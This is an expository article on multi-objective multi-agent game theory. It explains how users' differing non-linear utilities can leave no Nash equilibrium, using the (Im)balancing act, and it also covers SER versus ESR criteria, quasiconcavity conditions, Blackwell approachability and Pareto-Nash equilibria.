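# How disagreement among users can leave a multi-agent system without a stable outcome, and what negotiation, contracts and coalitions can add

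## Users, agents and outcomes with several objectives

A multi-agent system is a group of software agents that act in one environment, so that what each achieves depends partly on what the others do. Engineers have used such systems to model traffic control, electricity scheduling and negotiation. Each agent often acts for a different *user*, the person or organisation whose preferences count, and most users care about several objectives, such as cost, time and risk. Users who agree on the objectives may still weigh them differently, and their agents then favour different outcomes. An outcome is stable when no agent, or no group of agents, has a reason to abandon it. Whether a stable outcome exists depends on how the users value results, particularly on how they treat averages.

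### A commute with two objectives

*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, opens with a game about commuting. Two users, here called Ana and Ben, make the same journey, each by taxi or by train. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10 minutes, and if both choose it they share the ride and pay 10 each. The train takes 30 minutes and costs 5 per person, whether or not they travel together.

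| | Ben takes a taxi | Ben takes the train |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana takes a taxi** | Ana (−10, −10), Ben (−10, −10) | Ana (−20, −10), Ben (−5, −30) |
| **Ana takes the train** | Ana (−5, −30), Ben (−20, −10) | Ana (−5, −30), Ben (−5, −30) |

Each pair in brackets is a *payoff vector*, which gives the result of joint behaviour as one number for each objective. Here cost comes first and minutes second, and the numbers are negative because commuters want less of both.

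A *utility function* turns a payoff vector into one number that measures how good the result is for a given user. The simplest kind, a *linear* utility function, multiplies each objective by a fixed weight and adds the products. Suppose Ana weights cost at 0.9 and time at 0.1, while Ben weights cost at 0.3 and time at 0.7. For Ana the train is worth 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−30) = −7.5, the shared taxi −10 and a taxi alone −19. For Ben the train is worth −22.5, the shared taxi −10 and a taxi alone −13. Ana ranks the train first and Ben ranks it last, although they agree on the fares and journey times.

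The weights may be easier to read as a price on time. Ana would pay about 0.11 to save a minute (0.1 divided by 0.9) and Ben about 2.3. A shared taxi saves 20 minutes over the train for 5 extra, or 0.25 a minute, while a taxi alone costs 0.75 for each minute saved. Ana would pay less than either figure and Ben would pay more, so Ana prefers the train and Ben a taxi, whatever the other does. A commuter with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would pay about 0.43 a minute, so they would take a taxi only if it was shared.

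Some outcomes can be compared without weighting the objectives. One payoff vector *Pareto-dominates* another when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The shared taxi dominates a taxi alone because it is just as fast and cheaper, so nobody who dislikes both cost and delay would prefer to ride alone. Neither the train nor the shared taxi dominates the other, so the choice between them depends on the user's preferences.

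Fixed weights imply a fixed price per minute, however much the user has already spent, but people with budgets don't usually think that way. Any utility function that is not a fixed weighted sum is *non-linear*. A common form is a threshold, where the user gets a set reward if an objective reaches a required level and nothing if it falls short. Rădulescu and colleagues mention a commuter who has to keep within a monthly budget and be on time at least 75% of the time. Suppose this commuter, Carla, makes 20 trips a month on a budget of 200, and only the taxi arrives on time. She needs 15 taxi rides. Together with five train tickets, they cost her 175 if she always shares the taxi and 325 if she always rides alone, so whether she keeps to her budget depends on how somebody else travels. No weighted sum reproduces her preferences over money, because coming in 25 under budget earns her nothing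 extra, while going 25 over loses her the whole reward for keeping to it.

A user may also be unable to write down their utility function. Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of a patient weighing the chance of a cure against side effects. Designers can ask such a user to rank or score possible outcomes, then fit a function to the answers. The weight a user gives each objective can also change with circumstances. *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a rail traveller who cares most about arriving on time when in a hurry and most about the fare when booking well ahead.

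### The utility of the average and the average of the utilities

Carla judges her travel by the month, and a month mixes different kinds of trip. In game theory, a *pure strategy* fixes one course of action, while a *mixed strategy* gives each action a probability, as when a player tosses a coin and takes the taxi on heads. The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is roughly the average the player would get by using it many times. When every result is a single number, this average is enough to evaluate the strategy. When results are vectors, one can apply the utility function before or after averaging, and the two orders can give different values.

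In *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs*, Ropke, Roijers and colleagues (2022) show the difference with a commuter who wants a balance of speed and comfort. The commuter's utility is therefore the product of the two, p₁ × p₂. The result is (0, 2) one day and (2, 0) the next.

- *Average of the utilities.* Each day is worth 0, since one factor is always zero, and the average of 0 and 0 is 0. The technical name is expected scalarised returns (ESR), written E[u(p)].
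- *Utility of the average.* The average result is (1, 1), and 1 × 1 = 1. The technical name is scalarised expected returns (SER), written u(E[p]).

The gap can also be reversed. A user who prefers extremes, with utility p₁² + p₂², values each of those days at 4 but the average result (1, 1) at only 2.

With linear utility the gap vanishes, because a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums. If Ana takes the train half the time and shares a taxi the other half, her average result is (−7.5, −20). Her weights put that at −8.75, halfway between −7.5 and −10. *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) proves the equivalence for linear utilities in general. It notes that earlier work on games with several objectives mostly assumed linear utility, so the choice between the utility of the average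 and the average of the utilities never came up. It also reports that research on single agents that learn from rewards typically used the utility of the average, that game theorists typically applied the utility function to each result, and that both groups seldom said which they had chosen or why.

Which one is right depends on what the user experiences. The utility of the average fits someone who repeats an activity and lives with the accumulated result, like Carla with her monthly budget. If every occasion matters, as it does for a commuter who cannot be late on any day, the average of the utilities fits better, because a good monthly record doesn't make up for one late arrival.

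Users of both kinds can meet in one game. Ropke and colleagues imagine a small gym where an occasional visitor and a serious athlete each choose between running and lifting weights. The objectives are cardiovascular health (p₁) and strength (p₂). The visitor cares about each workout separately and puts extra weight on cardio, with utility p₁² + p₂. Running gives the visitor 17 if the athlete also runs and 26 if the athlete lifts, while lifting gives only 5 or 4, so the visitor always runs. The athlete wants balanced training over the long term, with utility p₁ × p₂ applied to the average. When the visitor runs, the athlete gets (4, 1) from running and (1, 4) from lifting, so doing the same exercise every day is worth 4. Splitting the days evenly between the two gives an average of (2.5, 2.5), which is worth 6.25.

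The athlete in this example mixes workouts because the mixture is better than any single workout. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, a player mixes so that the opponent cannot exploit a pattern. An analyst who scored each of the athlete's workouts separately would miss the benefit of mixing and would count running every day as no worse than a balanced schedule.

### Shared results and separate preferences

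Rădulescu and colleagues classify multi-agent problems with several objectives by what rewards the agents receive and whose preferences count. The agents may receive a *team reward*, which is the same payoff vector for everyone, or *individual rewards*, which can differ between agents. Ana and Ben, for example, can receive different vectors from the same joint behaviour because one may sit in a taxi while the other sits in a train. The preferences may form a *team utility*, as when all the agents work for one company, *individual utilities*, or a *social choice* utility, which an outside party such as a government uses to weigh the welfare of everyone involved.

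That would make six combinations, but the survey keeps five. It drops individual rewards with a team utility as unrealistic: agents that apply the same function to different vectors still end up with different utilities, and their interests may still conflict. (Usage has since drifted a little. Li and colleagues also speak of five settings, but they count individual rewards under a team utility as one of them and cite a method for it.)

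With a team reward and individual utilities, all users receive the same outcome but may value it differently, so the problem can be mistaken for pure teamwork. Consider a group of friends who each send an agent to help choose a joint holiday. They all care about the price, the distance to the beach, the hours of sun and the number of museums nearby, and they will all get the same hotel and the same weather. If they also shared one utility function, a single planner could search for the best joint plan, and the only difficulty would be the number of combinations. But a sunbather may prefer a beach hotel with nine hours of sun and one museum, while a museum-goer prefers a city hotel with five hours of sun and twelve museums. Each agent controls only its own part of the joint behaviour, and will use that part for its own user.

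With a shared vector, the friends can at least agree to rule out any Pareto-dominated holiday, such as one that is more expensive, cloudier and no better in any other respect. With individual rewards, even that step can fail. When Ana takes a taxi and Ben takes the train, the shared taxi dominates Ana's result (−20, −10), but nothing in the game dominates Ben's (−5, −30), so they cannot agree on whether to rule the outcome out. For this reason, Rădulescu and colleagues regard individual rewards as considerably harder to handle. Six years later, Li and colleagues still call optimisation under individual utilities "unsolved", and the method they propose uses weighted sums.

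### Stability against one agent

When every agent serves a different user, there is generally no outcome that is best for everybody, so researchers ask which outcomes would last. The standard answer, from the mathematician John Nash, is a *Nash equilibrium*, which is joint behaviour from which no agent can gain by changing only its own part. With Ana's and Ben's weights, the commuting game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which Ana takes the train and Ben takes a taxi alone. Ana would drop from −7.5 to −10 if she joined him in the taxi, and Ben from −13 to −22.5 if he joined her on the train.

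If both commuters instead have the middling weights of 0.7 on cost and 0.3 on time, each values the shared taxi at −10, the train at −12.5 and a taxi alone at −17. Both taking the taxi is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching to the train. Both taking the train is also an equilibrium, because anyone who switched would pay the full taxi fare. Pareto dominance applies to users as well as objectives. An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no other outcome makes some user better off without making another worse off. The train equilibrium is not Pareto efficient, because both users prefer the shared taxi.

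Having several equilibria is a problem because the agents have to settle on the same one. Rădulescu and colleagues note that in a repeated game, an agent may disrupt the chosen equilibrium out of spite, to improve its bargaining position the next time the group has to choose.

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) proves that every finite game with single-number payoffs has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may use mixed strategies. The proof defines a rule for adjusting behaviour. For every player, the rule raises the probability of each pure strategy that would do better than the player's current mixture, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some joint behaviour unchanged. At that point no pure strategy does better than the player's mixture, so the joint behaviour is an equilibrium. This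 follows because a mixture's payoff is the weighted average of the payoffs of the pure strategies in it, so at least one of them does no better than the mixture. If another strategy did do better, the rule would reduce the first strategy's probability, and the behaviour would change.

This argument requires a mixture to be worth the weighted average of its ingredients. That holds for users who average the utilities, whatever the shape of their utility functions, because one can replace each vector with its utility at the outset and play an ordinary game with single numbers. It fails for the athlete in the gym, who values the mixture at 6.25 and each ingredient at 4. The gym game still has an equilibrium, in which the visitor always runs and the athlete splits the days evenly, but Nash's proof no longer guarantees one. Rădulescu and colleagues proved that when users apply non-linear utilities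 to averages, there may be no equilibrium.

### Stability against a group, and agreements that bind

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its action alone, but a group may still gain by changing together. For example, neither of the two middling commuters on the train gains by leaving alone, but both gain if they talk on the platform and go to the taxi rank together. Stability against groups is stricter because it requires that no set of agents has a joint move that all its members prefer.

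Once the two commuters share the taxi, neither wants to get out. Other joint improvements aren't stable on their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs that Ropke and colleagues use, each player gets −2 if both defect and −1 if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Both players would gain by moving to cooperation together, but each would then gain by defecting again. A promise to cooperate therefore helps only if the players can't break it or wouldn't gain by breaking it.

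*Non-cooperative* game theory covers situations in which nobody can enforce a player's choice of strategy, while *cooperative* theory allows players to make binding agreements beforehand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives legally enforceable contracts as an example. Nash drew the line slightly differently. His non-cooperative players do not communicate at all, and his cooperative players communicate and form coalitions that an umpire enforces. The difference matters for agents that can exchange messages but have no umpire, because they are still playing a non-cooperative game under the modern definition.

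The word "cooperative" is also misleading because it means that agreements can be enforced, not that the players have goodwill toward each other. Rådulescu and colleagues stress that the players in a cooperative game typically keep their own utility functions. They still bargain hard, but they can rely on the resulting agreement. Enforcement also gives them more outcomes to choose from, since agents bound by an agreement can choose an outcome that is better for all of them than any equilibrium, such as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

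Binding agreements also don't require a common scale of welfare. Ana's −7.5 and Ben's −13 don't show that Ana is happier with her commute than Ben, because each number only ranks one person's results and gives the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Standard game theory doesn't compare players' utilities, and Nash thought it needlessly restrictive to assume that payoffs can be compared or transferred. Where players can pay one another, he proposed including the payments as moves in the game.

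Even when contracts can be enforced, agents must still decide whom to sign with. A *coalition* is a group of agents that agree to act together. A division of the agents into coalitions is unstable if a whole group would rather leave and form its own coalition, or if one agent would rather move to another coalition that is willing to take it. If all the members of any coalition valued its result equally, some division would always be stable in both respects. When members weigh the objectives differently, a stable division is no longer guaranteed, even if every utility function is linear and the weights are almost the same.

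## Why differing non-linear preferences can leave no equilibrium

Rădulescu and colleagues built a small game, the (Im)balancing act, to prove that there may be no equilibrium when users judge averages. Two agents each choose left (L), middle (M) or right (R). Both receive the same payoff vector, so any conflict between them comes from how their users value it.

| | Agent 2 plays L | Agent 2 plays M | Agent 2 plays R |
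|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays L** | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| **Agent 1 plays M** | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| **Agent 1 plays R** | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

This is like a shared budget of four units, with each agent controlling two. Playing L puts both of an agent's units into the first objective, playing R puts both into the second, and playing M puts one into each. The payoff vector lists the total units put into each objective, so its two numbers always add up to 4.

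User 1 has the utility function u₁ = p₁² + p₂² and prefers lopsided results, so (4, 0) is worth 16 and (2, 2) only 8. User 2 has u₂ = p₁ × p₂ and prefers balanced results, so (4, 0) is worth 0 and (2, 2) is worth 4. Under the SER criterion, both users apply their functions to the average result.

### No pair of strategies is stable

The game becomes much simpler if we code L, M and R as 0, 1 and 2, the number of units an agent spends on the second objective. Let t be the sum of the two agents' average codes. The expected payoff vector is then (4 − t, t), whatever mixtures produced it. An agent that plays L and R equally often has an average code of 1, exactly as if it always played M, and a user who looks only at averages has no reason to care which it does. (Rădulescu and colleagues also analyse a version without M, and the agents' incentives are the same.)

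Let d = |t − 2| be the distance from balance. Substituting (4 − t, t) into the two utility functions gives:

- u₁ = (4 − t)² + t² = 8 + 2d²
- u₂ = (4 − t) × t = 4 − d²

Agent 1 therefore gains whenever d grows, and agent 2 gains whenever it shrinks. Agent 2 can always bring d to zero, because if agent 1's average code is x, agent 2 can choose an average code of 2 − x, which lies in the permitted range from 0 to 2.

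Agent 1 can always undo this. If agent 2's average code is y, then L puts t at y, which is 2 − y from balance, and R puts t at y + 2, which is y from balance. The two distances add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more, and agent 1 can get at least 10.

No pair of strategies is an equilibrium, because one agent can always gain by changing its strategy. If d is above zero, agent 2 can raise its utility to 4 by restoring balance. If d is zero, agent 1 has a utility of 8 and can get at least 10.

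With pure strategies, the agents keep switching in a cycle. Starting from (L, L), agent 2 switches to R to balance the result, agent 1 follows it to R, agent 2 goes back to L, and agent 1 follows, which returns them to (L, L). Mixed strategies don't end the cycle as they would in rock-paper-scissors, because only the average code matters and agent 1 always prefers an extreme one.

### Why Nash's theorem does not apply

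*Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (2024) notes that in ordinary finite games, expected utility is linear in a player's own mixed strategy, so a mixture of two equally good replies is as good as either one. Agent 1, however, does worse by mixing. If agent 2 always plays M, L gives agent 1 an average of (3, 1) and R gives (1, 3), each with a utility of 10, but an even mixture of L and R gives (2, 2), with a utility of 8. Agent 1's only best replies are therefore pure L and pure R.

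Agent 1 does best with L (code 0) when agent 2's average code is below 1 and with R (code 2) when it is above 1, so agent 1's best reply jumps from 0 to 2 as agent 2's average code rises past 1. Agent 2's best reply moves smoothly from 2 down to 0 as agent 1's code rises. On a graph, the two lines of best replies could meet only where both codes equal 1, but agent 1's line jumps over that point. In the games that Nash's theorem covers, a player can fill such a jump by mixing, so the lines have to meet.

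Ropke and colleagues also describe this problem by treating every mixed strategy as a single move in a larger game with a continuous range of moves. An equilibrium of the original game is then a *pure* equilibrium of the larger one, and it was already known that continuous games may have no pure equilibrium. The larger game here does have a mixed equilibrium, but it requires agent 1 to toss a coin once at the start and then play L forever or R forever. The SER formula averages over that coin toss too, which gives agent 1 a utility of 8.

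The users' interests are also directly opposed, since u₁ + 2u₂ = 16 whatever the agents do. Opposition alone does not rule out an equilibrium. In ordinary games of this kind, von Neumann's minimax theorem ensures that a player loses nothing by announcing its mixed strategy first. In the (Im)balancing act, the agent that announces first does worse. If agent 1 commits first, agent 2 balances its strategy and they get 8 and 4. If agent 2 commits first, its best choice is an average code of 1, after which agent 1 goes to an extreme and they get 10 and 3. An equilibrium would have to give agent 1 at least 10 and agent 2 at least 4, and no outcome does.

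*The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations* (2015) describes a similar failure among players who minimise a cost. An equilibrium always exists if they minimise the expected cost, but may not if they minimise a concave measure of it, a class that includes the variance. Mixing tends to add variance, so a player who wants low variance has a reason to avoid mixing, much as agent 1 does.

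An equilibrium returns under ESR, where the users value each play separately and the game reduces to an ordinary one.

| | Agent 2 plays L | Agent 2 plays M | Agent 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays L** | 16, 0 | 10, 3 | 8, 4 |
| **Agent 1 plays M** | 10, 3 | 8, 4 | 10, 3 |
| **Agent 1 plays R** | 8, 4 | 10, 3 | 16, 0 |

In the equilibrium that Rădulescu and colleagues give, agent 2 always plays M while agent 1 plays L half the time and R half the time. Each play returns either (3, 1) or (1, 3), so the users get utilities of 10 and 3. Agent 1 would get only 8 by playing M. Agent 2 would average only 2 by playing L or R, with an even chance of 0 or 4. Under SER, the same behaviour produces an average of (2, 2), and agent 1 can go from 8 to 10 by always playing L.

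### Disagreement and non-linearity are both needed

If both users have the same continuous utility function, an equilibrium exists even when their preferences are non-linear. The set of joint strategies is closed and bounded, so some joint strategy maximizes the function, and neither agent can improve on it by changing its own strategy alone. Two users who like lopsided results would settle on (L, L) or (R, R), and two who like balance would settle on any pair of strategies with t = 2.

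If the users disagree but have linear utilities, SER and ESR coincide, so Nash's theorem applies. Suppose user 1 weights the objectives at 0.9 and 0.1, while user 2 weights them at 0.1 and 0.9. Agent 1 then always plays L and agent 2 always plays R, because each does best by pushing the outcome as far as it can toward the objective its user prefers. The result is (2, 2), which each user values at 2. If either agent alone switched to M, its user's value would fall to 1.2.

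With shared payoffs and continuous utilities, the equilibrium disappears only if the users disagree and at least one of them has a non-linear utility. User 1's preference for imbalance can be weak. With u₁ = p₁ + p₂ + 0.01 × (p₁ − p₂)², user 1 cares almost entirely about the total, which is always 4. The formula reduces to 4 + 0.04d², and agent 1 still leaves every balanced result. But when agent 2's average code is 1, agent 1 gains only 0.04 by leaving, which may not be worth changing strategy for. With the original utilities, by contrast, at least one agent can always gain two-thirds of a point or more by changing strategy.

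With individual rewards, there may be no equilibrium even if all users have the same utility function. Ropke and colleagues describe a game in which each player chooses A or B and both users have the utility p₁² + p₂².

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | (2, 0); (1, 0) | (1, 0); (0, 2) |
| **Player 1 plays B** | (0, 1); (2, 0) | (0, 2); (0, 1) |

Player 1 gets 4 if the actions match and 1 if they differ, and player 2 gets the reverse. In an ordinary game with these payoffs, both players would toss a coin, since any pattern can be exploited, but under SER neither will. If player 2 tosses a coin, player 1's average is (1.5, 0) from always playing A and (0, 1.5) from always playing B, each worth 2.25. Tossing a coin as well gives player 1 an average of (0.75, 0.75), worth only 1.125. The same is true for player 2. If neither player mixes, one of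 them can always gain by switching actions, so no pair of actions is stable.

*Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) adapts an example from Ropke and colleagues to show that there can be no SER equilibrium even if every utility function is continuous and strictly increasing in each objective. Such functions describe users who always want more of every objective, as most users do. The problem is therefore not limited to utility functions that may seem odd, such as p₁² + p₂².

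Threshold preferences can also leave no equilibrium. Suppose user 1 cares only about reaching 3 on at least one objective, a goal that a manager might set as a target, and gets a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Agent 1 can always succeed, because it can always move t at least 1 away from balance, to 1 or below or to 3 or above. User 2 still wants a balanced result, where agent 1 fails, so there is no equilibrium.

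### Which utility functions guarantee an equilibrium

Ropke and colleagues prove that an SER equilibrium always exists if every user has a continuous, quasiconcave utility function. A function u is *quasiconcave* if, for any two payoff vectors x and y and any mixing weight λ between 0 and 1,

u(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≥ min{u(x), u(y)}.

A utility function is quasiconcave if a mixture of two results is never worse than the worse of the two. A user with such a function prefers an average return on both objectives to an extreme return on one, and economists call these preferences well-behaved. Every linear utility function is quasiconcave. So is user 2's product, as long as the payoffs aren't negative. For example, (4, 0) and (0, 4) are each worth 0 to user 2, and their midpoint (2, 2) is worth 4. User 1 violates the condition, since the same two results are worth 16 each to user 1 and their midpoint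 only 8. The (Im)balancing act therefore lacks an equilibrium because of user 1's preferences, although user 2 must also disagree with user 1 for this to happen.

The theorem holds because quasiconcavity rules out the jump in agent 1's best replies. When the other agents' strategies are fixed, mixing two of an agent's strategies mixes their expected payoff vectors in the same proportions. If both strategies are best replies, a user with a quasiconcave utility function values any mixture at least as highly as either one, so every mixture is also a best reply. Ropke and colleagues then apply a known result that a continuous game has a pure equilibrium if every player's payoff is continuous and is quasiconcave in the player's own strategy.

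The continuity requirement excludes some ordinary users. Carla's utility, for example, jumps at her monthly travel budget, so the theorem doesn't cover her even if she never dislikes a mixture.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Rădulescu and colleagues describe a second three-action game that uses the same two utility functions and does have an equilibrium.

| | Agent 2 plays L | Agent 2 plays M | Agent 2 plays R |
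|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays L** | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| **Agent 1 plays M** | (3, 1) | (3, 2) | (1, 2) |
| **Agent 1 plays R** | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |

If both play M, the result (3, 2) is worth 13 to user 1 and 6 to user 2, and neither agent can do better alone. The paper also lists (L, L) and (R, R) as equilibria, but they are equilibria only if agent 2 has to switch actions completely. Agent 2 can gain by mixing actions, which checking only the cells of the table would miss. From (L, L), it can play M one time in six, which gives an average of about (3.5, 1.17) and raises its utility from 4 to about 4.08. From (R, R), playing M a quarter of the time raises its utility from 3 to 3.125.

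Ropke and colleagues show that checking the cells is enough if every user's utility is *quasiconvex*, meaning that a mixture is never better than the better of its two ingredients. The pure equilibria under SER and ESR are then the same. A pure strategy profile has the same utility under both criteria, since there is nothing to average. Every pure equilibrium under SER is therefore also one under ESR, because an agent that can't gain from any mixture can't gain from a single action either. The converse can fail if some user values a mixture above each of its ingredients, as (L, L) shows.

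Designers can therefore find all the pure equilibria for quasiconvex users by converting each payoff vector to a utility and looking for stable cells in the resulting table. This works even if some users judge averages and others judge single results, and extra objectives add work only at the conversion step. But the table may have no stable cells. When every user has a *strictly* convex utility, an agent will mix only actions that give exactly the same expected vector. This usually leaves pure strategies as the only candidates for equilibrium, and in the matching game above none of them is stable.

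For other users, converting first can give the wrong answer even when equilibria exist under both criteria. In another of Ropke and colleagues' examples, both players get (1, 0) if they both play A, (0, 1) if only one does, and (−10, 0) if neither does. Both users have the utility 0.1 × p₁ + max{0, p₁} × max{0, p₂}, so they want some of each objective. Under ESR, the only equilibrium is for both to play A, which is worth 0.1 to each. Under SER, that isn't an equilibrium, but it is one for one player to always play A while the other plays A 55% of the time and B 45%. The average payoff is then (0.55, 0.45), which is worth 0.3025 to each. A designer who applied the utility functions to the table first would miss this equilibrium and leave both users with about a third of the utility they could have had.

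### Agents that react to past results

The proof above covers only fixed strategies, where each agent chooses its probabilities once and keeps them. But users who judge averages need agents that play many times, and such agents can usually see past results. If agents can react to those results, agent 2 can force balance in the (Im)balancing act.

Agent 2 only has to play R when the running average of the second objective is below 2, L when it is above 2, and M when it is exactly 2. This works because a running total that starts at zero and adds the second objective minus 2 after each round always stays between −1 and 1. When the total is zero, agent 2 plays M, and the round changes the total by at most 1 in either direction. When the total is −1, agent 2 plays R, and the round adds 0, 1 or 2, depending on what agent 1 does. When the total is 1, agent 2 plays L, and the round subtracts 0,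 1 or 2.

After n rounds, the average is within 1/n of perfect balance, so user 2 has at least 4 − 1/n² and user 1 has at most 8 + 2/n². After 20 rounds, these bounds are 3.9975 and 8.005. Agent 1 can't prevent this, even by planning around the rule. Since user 2 can never get more than 4, neither agent can improve its long-run result by changing its behaviour, and the repeated game has a stable outcome of 8 for user 1 and 4 for user 2.

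The rule is a special case of a result from the first work on games with vector payoffs. Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, asked what a player can guarantee against a hostile opponent when results are vectors. It makes no sense to ask for "at least x", so Blackwell asked if the player can keep the result inside a chosen target set. Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, distinguish several versions of this goal:

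- A set is *satisfiable* if one fixed strategy lands in it against every opponent.
- A set is *response-satisfiable* if the player can land in it after seeing the opponent's strategy.
- A set is *approachable* if a player who learns from past rounds can bring the average result arbitrarily close to it, whatever the opponent does.

When payoffs are single numbers, the target "at least c" is satisfiable exactly when it is response-satisfiable, which is another way of stating the minimax theorem. When payoffs are vectors, a target can be response-satisfiable without being satisfiable. In an example from Abernethy and colleagues, a player picks a number x between 0 and 1, an opponent picks y, and the player wants the two to be equal. The player can always match a y it has seen, but no fixed x matches every y. Blackwell proved that repetition removes this difference for closed convex targets,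 which are approachable exactly when they are response-satisfiable.

Agent 2's target is the single point (2, 2), which is convex. No fixed strategy reaches this point against every opponent, but agent 2 can always reach it if it knows agent 1's strategy. By Blackwell's theorem, agent 2 can therefore approach the target by reacting to earlier rounds. *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability* (2015) describes the general method, which finds the point of the target closest to the running average and chooses the next action according to the direction between the two. Lecture notes from Columbia University give a general guarantee that the distance to the target shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, so a tenfold improvement can take a hundred times as many rounds. Agent 2 gets closer much faster, with a distance proportional to 1/T, because it can cancel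 any imbalance directly.

Agent 1 can't use the same method. Suppose its target is the set of results with at least 3 on one objective. If agent 1 knew agent 2's strategy, it could always reach this set, so the set is response-satisfiable. But the set has two separate parts, near (4, 0) and (0, 4), and an average of results from both can fall in the gap between them. The set therefore isn't convex, so Blackwell's theorem doesn't apply, and agent 2's rule keeps the average in the gap. The same feature of user 1's preferences removes the equilibrium in fixed strategies and prevents agent 1 from benefiting by reacting.

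The non-existence theorem therefore matters most when agents can't react, for example because their designers fix the probabilities before deployment or because an agent keeps no record of past results. When agents can react, the outcome may depend on whose target is convex. In this example, the user with the convex target gets everything they want, so User 1 has little reason to consider the outcome a fair compromise.

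### Equilibria that need no utility function

Another way to avoid the problem is to define stability without using utility functions. In a *Pareto-Nash equilibrium*, no agent can change its strategy to improve one of its objectives without worsening another of its own objectives. The idea goes back to work by Lloyd Shapley and Fred Rigby in 1959. Lin and colleagues extend it to *Markov games*, where agents act over several steps and their actions affect the situation they face next.

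A Pareto-Nash equilibrium always exists. Weighting each agent's objectives by any positive numbers and summing them turns the problem into an ordinary game with single-number payoffs, which has a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium is also Pareto-Nash, because an agent that could improve one objective without harming another would raise its weighted sum by doing so. Lin and colleagues also prove the converse, that every Pareto-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium for some choice of positive weights. Solvers for ordinary games can therefore find any Pareto-Nash equilibrium, given suitable weights.

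In the (Im)balancing act, though, every joint strategy is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, because the two objectives always add up to 4 and an agent can't increase one without reducing the other. These equilibria exist because the definition leaves out the preferences that made the agents move. It counts (2, 2) as stable even though user 1's utility could rise from 8 to 10, and (4, 0) as stable even though user 2's could rise from 0 to 4.

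Pareto-Nash equilibrium does work as a filter. If a user always wants more of each objective, any change that improves one objective without harming another also raises that user's SER utility. For such users, every SER equilibrium is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, so a designer looking for SER equilibria can discard any behaviour that isn't a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. This helps if some actions are wasteful, but rules out nothing if every choice is a pure trade-off.

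Lin and colleagues think their notion suits these games better than equilibria based on utility functions. Besides the problem of existence, they object that ESR can pick a result that is worse on average for every objective. Suppose one action gives (0.4, 0.4), two others give (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the user's utility is √p₁ + √p₂. ESR picks the first action, worth about 1.26, over the others, worth 1 each. But an even mixture of the other two averages (0.5, 0.5), which is better on both objectives. This objection is serious if the user experiences the average result. If the user experiences each result separately, it isn't clear that ESR's choice is wrong, because the mixture always gives them nothing on one objective.

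Their more practical argument is that users may not know their preferences in advance, or may change them. The rewards and the workings of the environment don't depend on the weights, so Lin and colleagues propose that agents first explore wherever their model is uncertain, then compute an equilibrium for whatever weights a user supplies. They tested this method in four simulated two-agent tasks, measuring how much an agent could still gain by deviating. In a negotiation task, the average gain was 5.8 with their method and between 18.5 and 20.6 with the four alternatives. Their method also did best in the other three tasks. But they had built the tasks to contain valuable options that random exploration rarely finds, and the advantage disappeared when they made those options easy to reach.

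All of these tests used weighted sums, and Lin and colleagues leave non-linear preferences to future work. Ropke and colleagues criticise earlier research on Pareto-Nash equilibria because it typically defines stability in terms of average payoff vectors (SER) but then analyses the game by applying weights to each result (ESR). This switch is valid only for linear utilities. In the (Im)balancing act, users 1 and 2 would each have to choose weights, but no fixed weights can express user 1's preference for both (4, 0) and (0, 4) over the midpoint, (2, 2). Equal weights make all three results equally good, and any other weights put the midpoint above one of the extremes.

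## What shared signals and communication add without enforcement

Agents that learn by trial and error keep adjusting to one another whether or not a stable outcome exists. In their 2020 paper, Rădulescu and colleagues had such agents play three games, first without and then with a shared signal that recommended an action to each agent. In later studies, agents could announce their intentions.

### Learning without a stable outcome

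The games were the (Im)balancing act, a version of it without M, and the second three-action game described above, where (M, M) is an equilibrium. User 1 again wanted lopsided averages and user 2 balanced ones. The agents played each game in 100 runs of 10,000 rounds. Each agent estimated the payoff vector that each of its actions would bring, and moved the estimate 5% of the way towards every new result. Before each round, it worked out which mixture of actions had the highest utility according to these estimates. Without signals, it instead picked a random action 10% of the time at first, and less often as the run went on.

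In the (Im)balancing act, the agents never settled on a joint strategy. During the last 1,000 rounds, they played (L, R) 28% of the time, (R, L) 26% and (M, M) 14%. All three give (2, 2), user 2's ideal result, so user 2 got that result in about two-thirds of rounds, compared with 73% in the version without M. This fits the earlier finding that agent 2 can keep the average near balance by reacting to past results, while agent 1 has no comparable way to keep it lopsided. But these percentages are pooled across all 100 runs, so they don't show how balanced the average was within any one run.

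In the third game, the agents ended up at (L, L), (M, M) or (R, R) about 95% of the time. Agent 2 could still have gained slightly by mixing actions at (L, L) or (R, R), but apparently the learning rule rarely found those gains.

In *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games*, Ropke, Roijers and colleagues (2022) used a different learning rule and found similar behaviour. In games without an equilibrium, the average utility over 100 runs levelled off while the strategies within each run kept cycling. A steady average is therefore poor evidence that the agents' strategies have settled.

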